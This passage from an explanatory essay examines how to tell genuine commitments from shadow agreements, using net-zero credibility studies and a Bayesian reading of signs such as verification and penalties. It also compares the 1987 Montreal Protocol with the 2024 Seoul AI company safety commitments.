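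Missing information is another sign of a shadow solution. An agency that spends £50 million on a new reactor design and nothing on studying what would happen if the cooling failed has left an obvious question unasked. Outsiders usually can't see which studies officials turned down, but they can list what a decision depends on and check whether anyone has studied it. Unpublished results are harder to interpret. A company that quietly drops a target may be hiding a failure it understands rather than deceiving itself. Other companies pursue climate goals but avoid publicity, which *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) calls "greenhushing".

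Excessive praise for an agreement is the easiest sign to check, because the speeches and the text are both public. A reader can look for the clause that would make each claim in a speech true. Exaggeration at a ceremony is normal, so it matters more if officials repeat the claim in budgets and plans. If a health ministry cuts its stockpiles because a treaty has "ended" the threat of pandemics, its officials probably believe the exaggeration.

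### Attempts to measure credibility

In 2023 Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues assessed the credibility of national net-zero targets in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*. They checked whether each target was legally binding, whether a credible plan supported it, and whether current policies would already reduce emissions over the next decade. They graded their confidence in each target as higher, lower or much lower, and about 90 per cent got one of the bottom two grades. CarbonCopy's *World at high risk due to the credibility gap in net-zero climate* reports that only 12 of the 35 targets were legally binding.

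The researchers also estimated how much warming depended on the doubtful targets.

| What governments do | Median projected warming this century |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.6°C |
| Also meet the higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| Also meet the lower-confidence targets | 2.0°C |
| Also meet the much-lower-confidence targets | 1.9°C |
| Also carry out all their national plans for 2030 | 1.7°C |

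Net-zero targets could therefore avoid 0.7°C of warming, but 0.5°C of that depended on promises the researchers had little confidence in. A similar gap remained in November 2026, when Climate Action Tracker projected 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.1°C if governments also met their binding long-term targets and their plans for 2030 and 2035.

At least one low grade now looks justified. The United States was in the "lower" group, according to Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023), and Straub and colleagues report that it had formally abandoned its target by September 2025. But the method gives nine targets in ten a poor grade, so some of those grades would turn out to be right even if the method were not very accurate. Australia had put its target into law and still got a poor grade, so a law alone isn't enough to earn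 a good one.

Rogelj and colleagues add that targets naturally come before the policies to meet them, and that promising what is already certain to happen isn't ambitious. A low grade therefore doesn't show bad faith.

Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, asked policy experts to judge national pledges. The experts thought the countries with the boldest pledges were also the most likely to keep them, and they rated Europe exceptionally well. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in their ratings than any other factor, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained very little.

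This finding is a reason not to treat every bold promise as empty. It doesn't show that boldness makes a promise credible, since well-run countries may both promise more and deliver more. The experts may also have given well-governed countries the benefit of the doubt. A credibility rating can also go out of date at the next election. The experts finished answering in 2020, and Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News, in *Is the Paris Agreement Working?*, that the poor American rating partly reflected the Trump administration's policies.

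According to APSIA, an association of international affairs schools, experts from wealthier countries mostly cited climate change as the reason for their countries' pledges, while experts elsewhere often cited cleaner air and economic growth. A government that benefits from keeping its pledge may be more reliable than one with only altruistic reasons, though it will probably stop acting once it no longer benefits.

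Companies make far too many promises for experts to read. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model trained on about two million paragraphs of climate text to analyse 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. The model identified climate commitments and classified each as specific or vague. Their "cheap talk index" is the share of commitments that are vague. They found that commitments increased by nearly 20 per cent over the period and cheap talk by almost 80 per cent.

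Publicly supporting a voluntary code on climate disclosure didn't make companies more specific. In most versions of the analysis, the code's supporters were vaguer than other companies. Companies that large investors had singled out for pressure through the Climate Action 100+ campaign were less vague. This fits the idea that an outsider who can penalize a company does more good than a pledge to be open.

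Vague language is less closely linked to emissions than the name of the index suggests. Bingler and colleagues found no link over the whole period. From 2017 to 2020, companies that used vaguer language increased their total emissions more, but the result for emissions from their own operations and the energy they bought depended on the statistical model. The index also doesn't distinguish sincere numbers from invented ones, so Finnair's new targets for 2025 and 2045 would count as specific either way.

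The latest net-zero stocktake, from November 2026, checks whether targets have particular features. Net Zero Tracker covers 4,062 governments and companies, of which 1,926 have a net-zero or similar target. Of the 137 national targets, 73 per cent are in law or formal policy, up from 67 per cent a year earlier. Among companies with targets, 78 per cent have a plan, but only 11 per cent meet all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria, up from 7 per cent. The criteria include interim targets, regular progress reports and openness about the use of carbon credits. The large gap shows that having a plan means little. But even meeting all seven criteria shows only that a company's documents are in order. The tracker shares this weakness with the index that failed to predict COVID-19 outcomes.

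### What one sign is worth

A feature is evidence that an agreement is genuine only if it is more common in genuine agreements than in shadow ones. Suppose that half of 100 agreements are genuine, and that 60 per cent of the genuine ones and 20 per cent of the shadow ones have independent verification. These percentages are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Of the 40 agreements with verification, 30 are genuine, so finding verification raises the chance that an agreement is genuine from 50 to 75 per cent. Of the 60 without it, 20 are genuine, so its absence lowers the chance to 33 per cent.

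The share of agreements that are genuine matters as much as the sign. If only 20 of the 100 agreements were genuine, 12 of those and 16 of the 80 shadow agreements would have verification, so finding it would raise the chance that an agreement is genuine from 20 to only 43 per cent.

Verification and penalties for breach usually appear together, because nobody can punish a breach that no inspector can detect. Finding both is therefore weaker evidence of a genuine commitment than it would be if they were unrelated. Suppose that half of 100 agreements are genuine, and that each feature appears in 60 per cent of the genuine agreements and 20 per cent of the shadow ones. If the features were independent within each group, an agreement with both would have a 90 per cent chance of being genuine. But suppose that 24 of the 30 genuine agreements with verification also have penalties, and so do 6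 of the 10 shadow ones. The chance is then 24 in 30, or 80 per cent, which is only 5 points higher than the 75 per cent for verification alone.

Other signs overlap in the same way. A large budget is part of the cost to the signatory, and a strict finance ministry may insist on both milestones and audits. An undemanding treaty can also show several signs at once, because governments readily accept inspectors and fines when they expect to comply without effort. Finding all seven signs is therefore much weaker evidence of a genuine commitment than it would be if the signs were independent.

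### Montreal and Seoul on the day of signature

The table applies the signs to the 1987 ozone treaty and the 2024 promises by AI companies. It is based on the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the Seoul text that the UK government published, and other facts known at the time.

| Sign | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | Seoul AI commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
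| Cost to the signatory | Probably high, since American industries said they had no acceptable substitutes | Low at first, but possibly very high if a model crossed a threshold |
| Departure from existing plans | A 50 per cent cut, though countries that still used CFCs in spray cans could make the first reductions cheaply | Small for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety frameworks, and larger for companies without one |
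| Near-term milestones | A freeze within months of taking effect, a 20 per cent cut from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998 | Publish a framework by the next summit |
| Budget and staff | A secretariat that members pay for, but no fixed sum to help poorer countries | "Sufficient resources", with no amount |
| Independent verification | None: countries report their own figures, and expert panels review the control measures | Outside evaluation "as appropriate" |
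| Consequences for breach | Left to the members' first meeting | None |
| Barriers to exit | No opting out of individual clauses, and trade bans against non-members | None, and companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons |

The Montreal Protocol does clearly better on milestones and exit, and probably on cost and departure from existing plans. It does badly on verification, penalties and money. A critic in 1987 who started with even odds that the treaty was genuine, and looked only for independent verification, would have lowered that estimate to 33 per cent and misjudged an agreement that became one of the most successful ever made.

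The only firm deadline in the Seoul text was for a document. The text's most demanding promise is not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", so a company could set them too high and still keep the promise.

The claims made about the two texts also differed. The Montreal Protocol named the elimination of the chemicals as its ultimate objective, so anyone could see that a 50 per cent cut fell short of it. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the commitments "ensure" that leading companies will provide transparency and accountability. This was an exaggeration, because companies may withhold commercially sensitive information under the commitments, and nobody can penalize them for withholding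 more. But the public could find a correction in the same press release, which quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that other regulation would "obviously" have to follow.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the Seoul commitments, because companies can't ban trade with outsiders or bind their governments. The table also doesn't show that the commitments were a shadow solution. Showing that would require evidence that the companies' interests explain the missing parts, such as a draft with outside inspectors that a signatory refused to accept.

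### Hindsight, gaming and false accusations

Anyone who compares these agreements today already knows that Montreal succeeded, and may give more weight to the trade bans than a reader in 1987 would have. That reader might have focused instead on the clause that let members cancel the 50 per cent cut. A fairer test would be to choose the signs and their weights in advance, apply them to the original texts of many agreements with the names removed, and only then check which agreements succeeded. The sample would have to include agreements that failed and have been forgotten.

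The study by Jiang and colleagues comes closest to such a test because it followed targets to the end. In their data, more ambitious targets weren't more likely to fail. Companies in countries with a freer press missed fewer targets and dropped fewer without explanation. In countries that required environmental disclosure, more targets were dropped without explanation, perhaps because an open failure is more embarrassing there. Disclosure rules may therefore do little unless they also make companies report what happened to their earlier targets.

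People who know the signs of a genuine commitment can produce them on purpose. If the makers of shadow agreements learned to include some form of verification in half of them instead of a fifth, finding it would raise the chance that an agreement is genuine from 50 per cent to only 55 per cent. Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that firms already adjust their wording when they expect algorithms to analyse it. Critics can make faking harder by checking what an inspector is allowed to open, and by giving more weight to signs that cost money.

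Wrongly discrediting a useful agreement does harm too. According to Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate*, credible pledges can make further pledges easier. Investors who expect governments to keep their word put money into new technology, which then gets cheaper. Falsely accusing an agreement of being empty can stop this process at the start. It also helps people who never wanted an agreement, since they can quote its disappointed supporters.

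How sure people should be that an agreement is genuine before trusting it depends on whether wrongly trusting it or wrongly rejecting it would do more harm. If wrongly trusting it would do three times as much harm, they should trust it only when the chance that it is genuine is above 75 per cent. The threshold should be higher for a danger that could be permanent, because misplaced trust may then do far more than three times the harm. It can be lower if the harm builds slowly and members can tighten the terms.

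Critics can usually support an agreement while naming what it lacks. For the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they could have asked for a fund for poorer countries and a procedure for handling breaches. For the AI safety commitments made in Seoul, they could have asked for an outside body with the right to examine each company's thresholds before the company relied on them. Sincere signatories have a reason to accept such a request or explain publicly why they can't, and their answer is new evidence about the agreement.
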